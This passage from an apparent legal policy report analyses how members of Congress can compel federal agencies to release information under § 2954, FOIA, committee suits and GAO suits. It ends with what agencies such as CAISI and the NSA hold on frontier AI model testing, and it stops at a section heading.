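Section 2954 orders agencies to submit information but, unlike FOIA, does not provide for lawsuits. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Prelogar, Harrington and colleagues, 2022), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, cites *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), under which judges will not infer a right to sue unless Congress intended to create one. The plaintiffs in the hotel case looked for a right to sue in four other statutes. Two of them offer little help, because the Declaratory Judgment Act lets a court declare the parties' existing rights but creates no new ones, and the All Writs Act only supports jurisdiction that a court already has.

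The APA is the best candidate for a cause of action. It allows suits by people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action, which includes a failure to act, and it requires courts to compel action "unlawfully withheld". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such claims to a discrete action that the law requires. Environmental groups could not use the APA to make an agency protect wilderness land better, because the statute let the agency choose how to do it. A duty to hand over requested documents is much more specific. Members must also have no other adequate remedy in court, and FOIA is arguably inadequate because of its exemptions.

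The government argues that Congress never meant § 2954 to be enforced in court. Prelogar noted that even the House's Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, the party leaders who set the chamber's position in litigation, had once argued that the statute was not enforceable. In the D.C. Circuit's 2022 order denying rehearing, Judge Rao doubted that Congress would have created such an unusual right in a statute that does not mention a cause of action. But statutes that people enforce through the APA normally do not mention one, and Congress passed the APA in 1946 partly to supply a general right to sue.

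The APA does not apply where another statute precludes review, even by implication. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders, because Congress had set up a process for producers and dealers that left consumers out. An agency could similarly argue that Congress expected members to bargain for information rather than sue for it.

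Nelson and colleagues answered that courts were already ordering officials to obey statutes in 1928, so Congress would have expected courts to enforce this one. But their examples involved private interests, such as a soldier's retirement pay. In May 1928, the month Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court dismissed a Senate committee's suit for Pennsylvania ballot boxes in *Reed v. County Commissioners* because the Senate had not authorized the committee to sue. The decision makes it harder to assume that legislators thought they could sue without express permission.

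Mandamus, an order requiring an official to perform a duty, is a possible fallback. The Mandamus Act covers duties "owed to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff must show a clear right, a clear duty and no other adequate remedy. The words "shall submit" help show a clear duty, but the dispute over what "any information" means makes the duty less clear. Mandamus is also unnecessary if the APA provides a remedy.

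Finally, members could ask a court to use its traditional power to stop officials from breaking the law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit used that power to hear a challenge to an executive order on federal contractors who permanently replaced strikers. But the Supreme Court described such claims very narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring that an agency have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific statutory prohibition. An agency's failure to hand over documents fits that description poorly.

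### Equitable discretion

Even if members have a cause of action, a judge may prefer to leave the dispute to Congress. The D.C. Circuit adopted this approach, called equitable discretion, in *Riegle v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1981). Senator Donald Riegle objected that five voting members of the committee, which sets monetary policy, had taken their seats without Senate confirmation. The court held that he had standing but dismissed his suit because his colleagues could give him substantial relief by passing, repealing or amending a statute. It said judges should generally dismiss legislators' suits in such cases, but should be more willing to hear a serious constitutional claim if no private person could bring it and Congress could not fix the problem.

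In *Leach v. Resolution Trust Corp.* (1994), a judge applied the doctrine to a request for information. Representative James Leach, the senior Republican on the House Banking Committee, wanted records on Madison, the failed savings and loan at the center of the Whitewater affair. He argued that an agency could not use FOIA's exemptions against a member of Congress. The judge dismissed the suit but left him free to sue as a member of the public.

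The agency had told the judge that small groups of members could get information another way, under § 2954 (the Seven Member Rule). Nelson and colleagues recount that twelve Republicans on the oversight committee then requested the same records under that section, and the agency complied. *Leach* is a weak precedent for dismissing a suit brought under the rule, because the rule was part of the answer to Leach's complaint that he could not persuade a hostile majority.

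It is unclear how much of the doctrine survives *Raines*. The D.C. Circuit developed the doctrine when it considered a legislator's injury separately from separation-of-powers concerns. Since *Raines*, courts have considered those concerns when deciding standing, so a judge who finds standing has already taken them into account. The Supreme Court has also become more skeptical of judge-made reasons for declining cases. It wrote in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a court's duty to decide cases within its jurisdiction is "virtually unflagging".

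But the D.C. Circuit treated equitable discretion as an open issue in 2020. The APA also preserves a court's power to dismiss a case or deny relief on equitable grounds, and injunctions, declarations and mandamus are all discretionary. So even a judge who doubts that *Riegle* is still good law could refuse a remedy for much the same reasons.

The members' best answer is that Congress already acted when it passed § 2954, which is largely why Judges Baird and Cobb declined to apply the doctrine. Riegle wanted a court to do what his colleagues had not done, whereas requesters under § 2954 want an agency to obey an existing law.

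### What the request covers

The narrow reading of § 2954, under which members can request only what the 128 abolished reports contained, is weaker than the broad one. Congress defined the right by the oversight committee's jurisdiction, which would be a strange way to preserve access to a fixed list of reports that had gone to various committees. Judge Baird also adopted the broad reading in her census ruling, which was later vacated.

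Agencies have also acted as if the broad reading were right. Nelson and colleagues quote one agency's acknowledgment that § 2954 "compels" it to disclose what seven members request. GSA followed that reading when it released the first lease records, and its inspector general later found that refusing the members' next requests departed from the agency's policy. None of this binds a court, but it makes the narrow reading look like an argument GSA adopted for the lawsuit.

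Under the broad reading, a judge still has to decide whether a request concerns a matter "within the jurisdiction of the committee". The chamber's own rules are the obvious place to look. House Rule X requires the oversight committee to review the efficiency of government activities "at all levels", so a request about how an agency awards contracts, spends money or runs a program should qualify.

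A request about the substance of a policy that another committee handles, such as a weapons program, would be a harder case. Rule X also lets the oversight committee investigate "any matter" at any time, and members could argue that this extends its jurisdiction to everything. An agency could reply that the power to investigate differs from jurisdiction, because otherwise the limit in § 2954 would have no effect in the House.

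A judge may be reluctant to choose between these readings, because courts usually leave each chamber to interpret its own rules. The safest request is for information about how the agency manages the program, since that avoids the issue.

### Grounds for withholding

By 2023, the only documents still in dispute in the hotel case were legal opinions and drafts on whether President Trump's trusts complied with the lease's ban on elected officials. GSA withheld them, citing executive and attorney-client privilege. Nelson and colleagues conceded that GSA would probably win under FOIA, but argued that the answer under § 2954 was unsettled because the section has no express exemptions.

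The lack of exemptions probably does not remove every privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law had left the state secrets privilege intact, partly because the law never mentioned it. The Court also wrote in *Mazars* that recipients of congressional subpoenas keep their common-law and constitutional privileges. If a subpoena approved by a committee does not override those privileges, a letter from seven members probably does not either.

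The strongest form of executive privilege covers communications between the President and close advisers. Because this privilege comes from the Constitution, a statute cannot simply abolish it, but a strong enough need can overcome it. In *Senate Select Committee v. Nixon* (1974), the D.C. Circuit required a committee to show that White House tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee failed, partly because the House already had copies. A statute requiring that an agency "shall submit" information does not remove the need for such a showing.

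The deliberative branch of executive privilege, which protects opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, is easier to overcome. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit said that this protection disappears when there is reason to believe officials engaged in misconduct. It generally does not cover facts, such as a tenant's income. Because courts regard the protection as partly constitutional, a judge would probably weigh the members' need for the information instead of holding that § 2954 completely overrides the privilege. In *Committee on Oversight v. Lynch* (2016), a judge in Washington let the Justice Department raise the privilege against a House subpoena, but ordered disclosure because the department had already made much of the same information public.

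Attorney-client privilege comes from common law, so Congress could remove it by statute. A judge would probably expect clearer words than "shall submit". The hotel plaintiffs would have had a better argument if GSA had publicly adopted a legal opinion as its reason for approving the lease, because an agency can lose protection for advice it adopts as policy.

Classified information is harder to get. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's control over it to the Constitution and said courts hesitate to interfere unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Section 2954 does not mention secrets, and Congress has written separate laws for keeping the intelligence committees informed. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but that does not entitle them to every classified document. Most likely, an agency would have to release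 the unclassified parts and could negotiate over the rest.

By contrast, § 2954 probably overrides the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". A statute requiring an agency to give information to members appears to authorize disclosure. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop an agency from giving a company's secrets to a House subcommittee, presuming that congressional committees would handle them responsibly. A company could argue that seven members acting alone deserve less trust, but that argument is weak because § 2954 expressly covers requests from seven members.

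A more specific secrecy law could still defeat a request. The law on tax returns is the clearest example. Congress first gave certain committees access to returns in 1924, and the current statute specifies who may see them and how. A judge is unlikely to let seven members avoid those conditions by citing a general statute.

Agencies and members can often settle these disputes by agreeing to keep documents confidential. When GSA released lease records in January 2017, it asked the members not to share them without its written approval. But an agency has no legal remedy if a member reads a confidential document aloud at a hearing, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits or prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings.

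### Is the statute constitutional?

The government could also argue that § 2954 itself violates the separation of powers. It told Mehta that the members' use of the statute could raise "serious constitutional concerns", and Rao developed the argument in 2022. She objected that Congress cannot hand its investigative power to individual members. She also relied on *Lujan*, where the Supreme Court said Congress may not turn the public's general interest in lawful government into an individual right to sue, because that would transfer the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out to judges. Rao thought a suit under § 2954 would do much the same. Finally, she argued that it would let party leaders avoid responsibility for investigations by their own members.

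The members said Congress's authority comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to help carry out its powers. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that the subpoena in *McGrain* came from a committee of only five senators. Rao could answer that the Senate had created that committee for the investigation, whereas seven members can use § 2954 without the House's approval.

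In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the way Congress had chosen members of the Federal Election Commission. It said that people chosen by Congress could still do "investigative and informative" work, but that enforcing the law through lawsuits is the executive's job. Legislators' right to request information therefore looks secure, but their right to sue for it is more vulnerable.

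A judge who takes the constitutional objection seriously could avoid striking down § 2954 by holding that members of Congress have no cause of action, since courts prefer a reasonable interpretation that avoids a constitutional problem. Agencies would still have a legal duty to answer, but members could not enforce it. This is probably the government's best way to win without asking a court to invalidate a 1928 law.

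### Court orders and delay

The hotel plaintiffs asked for a declaration that GSA had violated § 2954 and an order to produce the records without redactions. A court could grant both, but it might first order something narrower. GSA's refusal letter had not mentioned § 2954, so a judge could have told the agency to reconsider the requests under the correct statute. If an agency claims that documents are privileged, a judge could require it to list them with reasons and could inspect disputed pages privately, as judges do in FOIA cases. An official who disobeyed a final order would risk being held in contempt.

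Members who sue may not stay in office long enough to benefit. Seventeen members sued in 2017. By November 2022, six had died, left the House or the committee, or declined to appeal. After the next Congress began in January 2023, only five of the remaining eleven were still on the committee.

Prelogar agreed that these departures had not made the case moot, because a court could still order GSA to give the documents to the five. But she argued that § 2954 no longer entitled them to that order, since there were now fewer than seven requesters. No court ruled on this argument, and the text gives it little support. The agency's duty arises when seven members make a request, and nothing requires all seven to stay on the committee. Prelogar's reading would let an agency escape its duty by delaying until enough of them left.

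Replacing a departed plaintiff is difficult. When a public officer who is suing or being sued in an official capacity leaves office, federal court rules automatically substitute the successor. The hotel case continued without interruption as four people led GSA in turn. But to establish standing, the members had to say their injury was personal, so they could not easily invoke a rule for official-capacity suits.

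The members' replacements could make a new request, but since 2023 a House order has required the chair to join it. Prelogar and the members' lawyers agreed that the order did not appear to affect earlier requests, so a minority has good reason to preserve an old one.

It is less clear whether a request outlasts the Congress in which members made it. House subpoenas expire with the Congress because the next House is legally a new body, but § 2954 sets no expiry date. The government did not treat the hotel requests as expired in 2023, three Congresses after members made them. A court might hold that a request expires with the Congress if it considered the right to belong to the committee, but would have little reason to if it thought the right belonged to the members personally.

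An agency can also make a case moot by releasing the documents. HHS released the Medicare estimates soon after the members appealed, which kept an appeals court from ruling on Judge Morrow's decision. Members may not mind if they get what they asked for, but an agency can use this tactic to avoid an unfavorable precedent.

Senators would be better placed to outlast an agency because they serve six-year terms and the Senate continues from one Congress to the next. A group of more than five could also lose a member and still have enough if a court accepted Prelogar's argument about numbers.

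## Which other routes to agency information can end in court?

Standing is a serious problem in § 2954 suits because the plaintiffs are individual legislators. Other routes involve a different plaintiff or a legislator suing in a different role. A chamber of Congress can sue, usually through a committee. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can sue for records the office needs. Any legislator can sue under FOIA as an ordinary requester. Of these routes, only FOIA lets a minority member go to court without anyone's approval, but it also gives agencies the most grounds for refusal.

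### Suits by a chamber or committee

The D.C. Circuit recognized the House's standing in a case that the House had not started. In June 1976, a House subcommittee investigating warrantless wiretaps subpoenaed AT&T for the letters in which the FBI had requested lines for wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it because it feared the letters would reveal which foreign agents the government was watching. The subcommittee's chairman, John Moss, joined the case as a defendant, and the House passed a resolution authorizing him to represent it.

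In *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1976), the D.C. Circuit had no doubt that the House itself could go to court to defend its power to investigate, and that it could choose a member to act for it. Because the House had chosen Moss, the court did not decide whether a member acting alone could defend the subpoena power. It also did not enforce the subpoena, but sent the two sides back to negotiate. They had nearly agreed that the subcommittee would get edited memoranda about the taps instead of the letters, and disagreed mainly about how the subcommittee could check the editing.

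The talks narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. The department offered to show the subcommittee unedited versions of ten of the 217 memoranda on foreign taps, and the subcommittee wanted a quarter of them. The D.C. Circuit (1977) then rejected both the executive's claim to absolute discretion over national security and the subcommittee's claim that no court could review its subpoena. It let the subcommittee's staff pick ten memoranda at random and left the trial judge to settle disputes in private. AT&T still could not release the letters. A year after issuing its subpoena, the House had established its standing but had gained only a way to check the executive's editing.

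In *Committee on the Judiciary v. Miers* (2008), a House committee sued Harriet Miers, a former White House Counsel who had refused to appear when subpoenaed to answer questions about the firing of federal prosecutors. The House authorized the suit after it held her in contempt and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Judge John Bates ruled that the committee had standing, that the Declaratory Judgment Act let it sue, and that Miers had to appear. But the D.C. Circuit put his order on hold, noting that the House's term would end before the appeal could finish. Miers gave a closed interview in 2009, under a new President and two years after the subpoena.

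The same committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn in April 2019 to testify about whether President Trump had obstructed Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation. It wanted the testimony partly to help it decide whether to recommend impeachment. The White House told McGahn not to appear, arguing that Congress cannot compel a President's close advisers to testify. The committee sued that August, and in November District Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ordered McGahn to appear.

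In *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020), seven of the nine participating judges on the en banc D.C. Circuit agreed that the committee had standing to enforce its subpoena. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that a person who receives a valid subpoena has a legal duty to comply, so McGahn had denied the committee something it was entitled to, much as the voters in *Akins* lacked information the law required. The injury was also particular to the committee, which had used subpoena power delegated by the House and had the House's authorization to sue. In *Bethune-Hill*, by contrast, one chamber had tried to assert an interest that belonged to both chambers.

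Rogers read *Raines* as a decision about individual members. The Supreme Court had relied on four circumstances in that case: the injury was abstract and widely shared, historical practice weighed against such suits, neither house had authorized the suit, and other remedies remained. She found none of these in McGahn's case. The Justice Department's own opinions supported her finding on remedies, because its Office of Legal Counsel had concluded in 1984 and 1986 that a civil suit was the only practicable way for a house to enforce a subpoena against an official who claimed executive privilege.

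The government also warned that lawsuits would replace negotiation. Rogers expected the opposite, because an administration that cannot be sued has little reason to bargain. She noted that President Clinton had reached agreement with a Senate subcommittee only after the Senate threatened to go to court. Judge Rao later argued in *Maloney* that members who could sue would have less reason to bargain. A credible threat of a lawsuit could plausibly make the agency more willing to negotiate and the requester less willing. Rogers's point about incentives applies as much to seven members with a statutory right as to a committee. But she also relied on the House's authorization, which the seven members lack, and a judge could use that against them.

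### The fight over a cause of action

Three weeks after the en banc decision, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to dismiss the case against McGahn again, in a separate ruling also named *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020). Judge Thomas Griffith wrote that the committee had no cause of action. A law Congress passed in 1978 let the Senate sue to enforce subpoenas, but it left out the House and excluded cases in which the executive asserts a governmental privilege. Griffith thought judges should not create a right to sue that Congress had withheld both from the House and in privilege cases.

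The committee had also relied on the courts' traditional power to order officials to obey the law. Griffith answered that this power covers only the kinds of relief that courts have traditionally given, and that the committee could not name a single suit before the 1970s in which a chamber sought such an order against the executive. He also held that the Declaratory Judgment Act did not give the committee a right to sue. He invited Congress to pass a statute if it wanted the House to have that right.

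Rogers dissented, arguing that the constitutional power to compel testimony implies a power to sue. She also agreed with Judge Bates in *Miers* that the wording of the Declaratory Judgment Act requires no separate cause of action. Griffith had the better argument about the Act, because the D.C. Circuit had already said that it does not provide a cause of action. His inference from the Senate law is weaker, because the committee that reported the bill wrote that leaving out federal officials was not a finding that courts lacked authority to hear suits against them. Members who use § 2954 face a similar problem, but they can at least point to a statute that requires the agency to answer.

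In October 2020, the full court agreed to rehear the case, vacating the panel's judgment. The two sides settled in May 2021, after President Biden took office. The agreement, attached to the House Judiciary Committee and Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Dismiss Appeal, and Consent Motion to Vacate Panel Opinion* (2021), gave the committee a closed, transcribed interview with McGahn. Members could ask about events involving him in the public parts of Mueller's report and about whether the report was accurate. Justice Department lawyers could tell him not to answer anything else.

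McGahn answered questions on June 4, 2021, more than 25 months after the subpoena. By then the House had impeached Trump twice and Trump had left office. Legal experts in Roll Call's *House Democrats get little from Trump era subpoena fight* (2021) said the outcome did little for congressional oversight and might have weakened it.

The committee also wanted Griffith's opinion vacated, because the executive branch had argued in another case that an opinion still binds judges after the court vacates the judgment. Courts do not normally vacate a ruling just because the parties settle, but the Justice Department consented, though it still thought Griffith was right, and the full D.C. Circuit granted the request in *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2021). Whether the House has a cause of action therefore remains undecided in the D.C. Circuit.

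A minority cannot start this kind of suit because it controls neither the subpoena nor the vote to authorize the case, as Senator Schumer's proposed suit over the Epstein files illustrates. Under Rogers's reasoning, that vote is part of what makes the committee the right plaintiff, so a ranking member who sued alone over an ignored subpoena would be claiming an injury that belongs to the House. In practice, this route is available when the President's opponents control a chamber, as they did with the House in both *Miers* and *McGahn*.

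### The Government Accountability Office

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has a right to agency records under 31 U.S.C. § 716. If an agency does not provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond. The Comptroller General can then send a report to the President, the budget director, the Attorney General, the agency and Congress, and after another 20 days can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

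The Comptroller General cannot sue over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically exempts from GAO's access. The President or the budget director can also stop a suit by certifying that FOIA would let the agency withhold the record as deliberative or law enforcement material and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

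In April 2001, when Democrats were the House minority, Representatives John Dingell and Henry Waxman, the senior Democrats on two committees, asked GAO to examine the energy policy group led by Vice President Cheney. GAO eventually narrowed its demand to matters such as whom the group had met and what it had cost. Comptroller General David Walker sued Cheney in February 2002, the first time GAO had taken a federal official to court for records.

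Judge Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* in December 2002 because Walker had no personal stake and Congress had not asserted a stake of its own. Neither house had authorized the suit. Walker did not appeal. Six years later, Bates reached a different result in *Miers*, largely because the House had authorized that suit.

Congress responded 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The amended § 716 authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the records GAO needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to treat that authorization as continuing until Congress repeals it. Both houses have now approved such suits in advance, which addresses Bates's concern about authorization.

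The amended section may not resolve the rest of the standing problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Article III Courts* notes that legislative branch entities must also show standing, and under footnote 3 of *Raines* a statute cannot give standing to a plaintiff who has no injury. The Comptroller General's best reply is that the injury is to Congress, which has chosen who may sue over it, as the House chose Moss in the AT&T case. A judge might still want Congress to approve a lawsuit over the particular dispute. No court is known to have ruled on the amended section.

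GAO must evaluate a program when either house orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Under its published protocols, GAO gives first priority to work required by law, then to requests from congressional leaders, committee chairs and ranking members. Requests from individual members come last, and GAO says it generally lacks the resources to take them. Because ranking members have the same priority as chairs, the minority can use this route more easily than a subpoena. But a ranking member cannot make the Comptroller General sue, and normally receives GAO's report on the records rather than the records themselves.

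### Suing under FOIA

An agency normally has 20 working days to decide a FOIA request, after which the requester can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify what it withholds.

Representative Patsy Mink and 32 other members sued in August 1971 for the advice President Nixon had received about a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. The government carried out the test that November. The Supreme Court did not rule until January 1973, in *EPA v. Mink*, and it ruled mostly against the members. It held that judges could not question whether the government had been right to classify a document, or inspect classified papers to separate the harmless parts. Agencies could also withhold advice and opinions in unclassified papers, but not facts they could separate from them.

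Congress rewrote the exemption for classified records in 1974, over President Ford's veto. The exemption now covers only records that the executive has *properly* classified, and judges may inspect them privately. Judges still usually defer to an agency's account of how disclosure would harm national security.

Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that agencies obtain from companies and other outsiders. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped a requirement that disclosure threaten substantial competitive harm. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government promised to do the same. This exemption will often be an obstacle for a legislator who wants to know what a company told its regulator.

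The exemption for internal memoranda covers deliberations before a decision and confidential legal advice, the material GSA was still withholding at the end of the hotel case. Since 2016, an agency can withhold such material only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, so it should not withhold a draft merely because it is a draft.

FOIA also states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". Representative Leach argued from this that an agency could not use FOIA's exemptions against a member. But the clause only stops an agency from citing FOIA as its reason for refusing Congress. It does not require the agency to hand anything over, so a legislator who wants more than the public gets needs another law that requires disclosure.

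It is also doubtful that one member counts as "Congress". The House committee that reported the FOIA bill in 1966 wrote that members have the same rights under it as anyone else, and that Congress has additional rights. In *Murphy*, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to treat committee chairs as the only official voice of Congress, but the congressman in that case already had the document. The clause may be more useful to members who invoke § 2954, because that section does impose a duty. They could argue that FOIA forbids an agency from citing a FOIA exemption to refuse their request.

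FOIA can also fail because nobody processes the request. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services closed the FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued. Judge Timothy Kelly refused to order interim relief that June. Law&Crime reports that in 2026 he held that CREW had standing to claim that the closure amounted to a practice of violating FOIA. CREW said several of its requests had gone unanswered for months. Kelly left the main claim for trial.

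### Is DOGE an agency?

FOIA applies only to an "agency". The Trump administration relied on that limit when CREW requested records in January 2025 from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was leading the administration's cuts to federal staff and contracts. DOGE is part of the Executive Office of the President. FOIA's definition of an agency names that office, but the Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that the definition excludes units whose only function is to advise and assist the President. Courts therefore ask whether a unit has "substantial independent authority".

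The administration says the executive orders creating DOGE gave it only an advisory role. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026), CREW answers that undisputed facts, including the President's statements, show DOGE using enormous independent authority across the government. Judge Christopher Cooper found in March 2025 that DOGE was probably an agency, then let CREW gather evidence on that question, including sworn testimony from DOGE's acting administrator, Amy Gleason.

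In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to narrow that evidence-gathering. It said that the ability to persuade others does not make a unit an agency, and that courts should be cautious about demanding internal executive communications. CREW dropped its requests for DOGE's recommendations, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the rest. The government appealed again. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Solicitor General John Sauer objects that CREW would get much of what it had requested under FOIA before any court had decided that FOIA applied.

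The Supreme Court took the case on October 13, 2026. The petition concerns how much evidence CREW may gather, not directly whether DOGE is an agency. The ruling could still settle that second question in practice, because a requester who can use only the executive orders as evidence will struggle to prove that a unit did more than the orders authorized. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records*, argument is expected in early 2027 and a decision by that summer, about two and a half years after CREW's request.

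Legislators could not easily avoid this problem by using § 2954, which also covers only agencies. Its definition of an agency, unlike FOIA's, does not mention the Executive Office of the President.

The table compares these routes with § 2954 and with the detention visits at issue in *Neguse*.

| Route | Who decides to use it | What the plaintiff must show | How long it has taken | Where it has failed |
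|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber or committee suit | The chamber's majority | A valid subpoena, authorization to sue and a cause of action | About two years from subpoena to interview in *Miers* and *McGahn* | The House's cause of action is unsettled, and the Senate's statute excludes claims of governmental privilege |
| GAO suit | The Comptroller General, often after a request from a chair or ranking member | A need for the records, no certification or other bar, and standing | About 20 months from request to dismissal in *Walker v. Cheney* | Lost on standing in 2002; the 2017 amendment is untested |
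| FOIA suit | Any person, including any legislator | A proper request to an "agency" for records that no exemption covers | 17 months in *Mink*; over 22 months so far for DOGE's records, with the case still pending | Classified, commercial and deliberative records; slow processing; White House units |
| Seven Member Rule (§ 2954) | Seven House committee members, including the chair under the current House order, or five senators | Personal injury, a cause of action and a matter within the committee's jurisdiction | More than five years in the hotel case, with no ruling on the merits | No surviving judgment enforces it, and *Maloney* is vacated |
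| Detention visits (Section 527) | Any member | Personal injury and the use of restricted money to keep the member out | Under five months to a first interim ruling; appeal pending | May not apply if DHS pays with other money |

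## What do federal agencies know about frontier AI?

Whichever route a legislator takes, the request must concern information that an agency has. Agencies hold much more information about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) than they publish. Most of it comes from companies that cooperated voluntarily, since no general federal law requires developers to show the government a model before releasing it. The rest comes from purchases, regulation, and the agencies' own testing and intelligence work.

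| Information | Main holder | How the agency got it | Confidentiality | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models, some unreleased | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | Terms unpublished; some testing is classified | The number of tests and a few reports, recently on Chinese models |
| Hacking benchmarks and early access to models | National Security Agency (NSA), with the Treasury and Homeland Security | Voluntary framework | Classified benchmarks; nondisclosure terms | The order behind the framework, but not the framework |
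| Records of the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic | Commerce Department | Export-control powers | Largely confidential by statute | The main dates and outcome |
| Contracts and product tests | Defense Department, GSA | Purchases | Contract terms and trade-secret law | Some prices and spending ceilings |
| Tests of nuclear knowledge | Energy Department | Voluntary partnerships | Nuclear secrecy law | Companies' summaries |
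| Foreign AI and AI-enabled threats | Intelligence agencies | Their own collection and, probably, company reports | Classified | Short warnings |
| Agencies' own uses of AI | Each agency | Internal records that a statute requires | Sensitive uses left out | Yearly lists |

### Tests before release

CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* traces it to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. CAISI had no statute of its own in May 2026. A month later the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

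OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding.

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure abilities that the safeguards would normally block. CAISI may therefore know about dangerous abilities that ordinary customers never see. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, so copies of the results may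 exist outside the Commerce Department.

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their terms. It said they support information-sharing and allow testing in classified settings, but it didn't say whether CAISI needs a company's consent before giving Congress a test result. This matters to legislators because an agency that has promised a company secrecy will probably cite that promise when it refuses a request.

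CAISI's predecessor published reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. But in June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

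The pause had at least one exception. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a Chinese model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The testers have scores for leading American models, but the public cannot match them to companies because the models were unnamed.

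In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The story, which La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had a budget of $10 million a year. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's own files would still belong to the Commerce Department, which is plainly an agency. But if staff start keeping their findings only at the White House, a requester could face the same dispute as in the DOGE case over whether the office that holds them is an agency.

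### A framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order that led to the pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second way for the government to learn about unreleased models. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

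Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The access comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with Congress. It also bars using this part to create a mandatory licensing system. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November to make the reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

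The same order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and patching software flaws. If it works as planned, the government will also have a running list of unpatched flaws that AI has found.

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered the information. He called the process "productive".

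On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests for the framework with two White House offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked first for the framework's complete text. Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1, seeking faster disclosure, and reached an agreement with the government that month. One of the White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A legislator who filed the same FOIA request would have no better claim to the text.

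### The order against Anthropic

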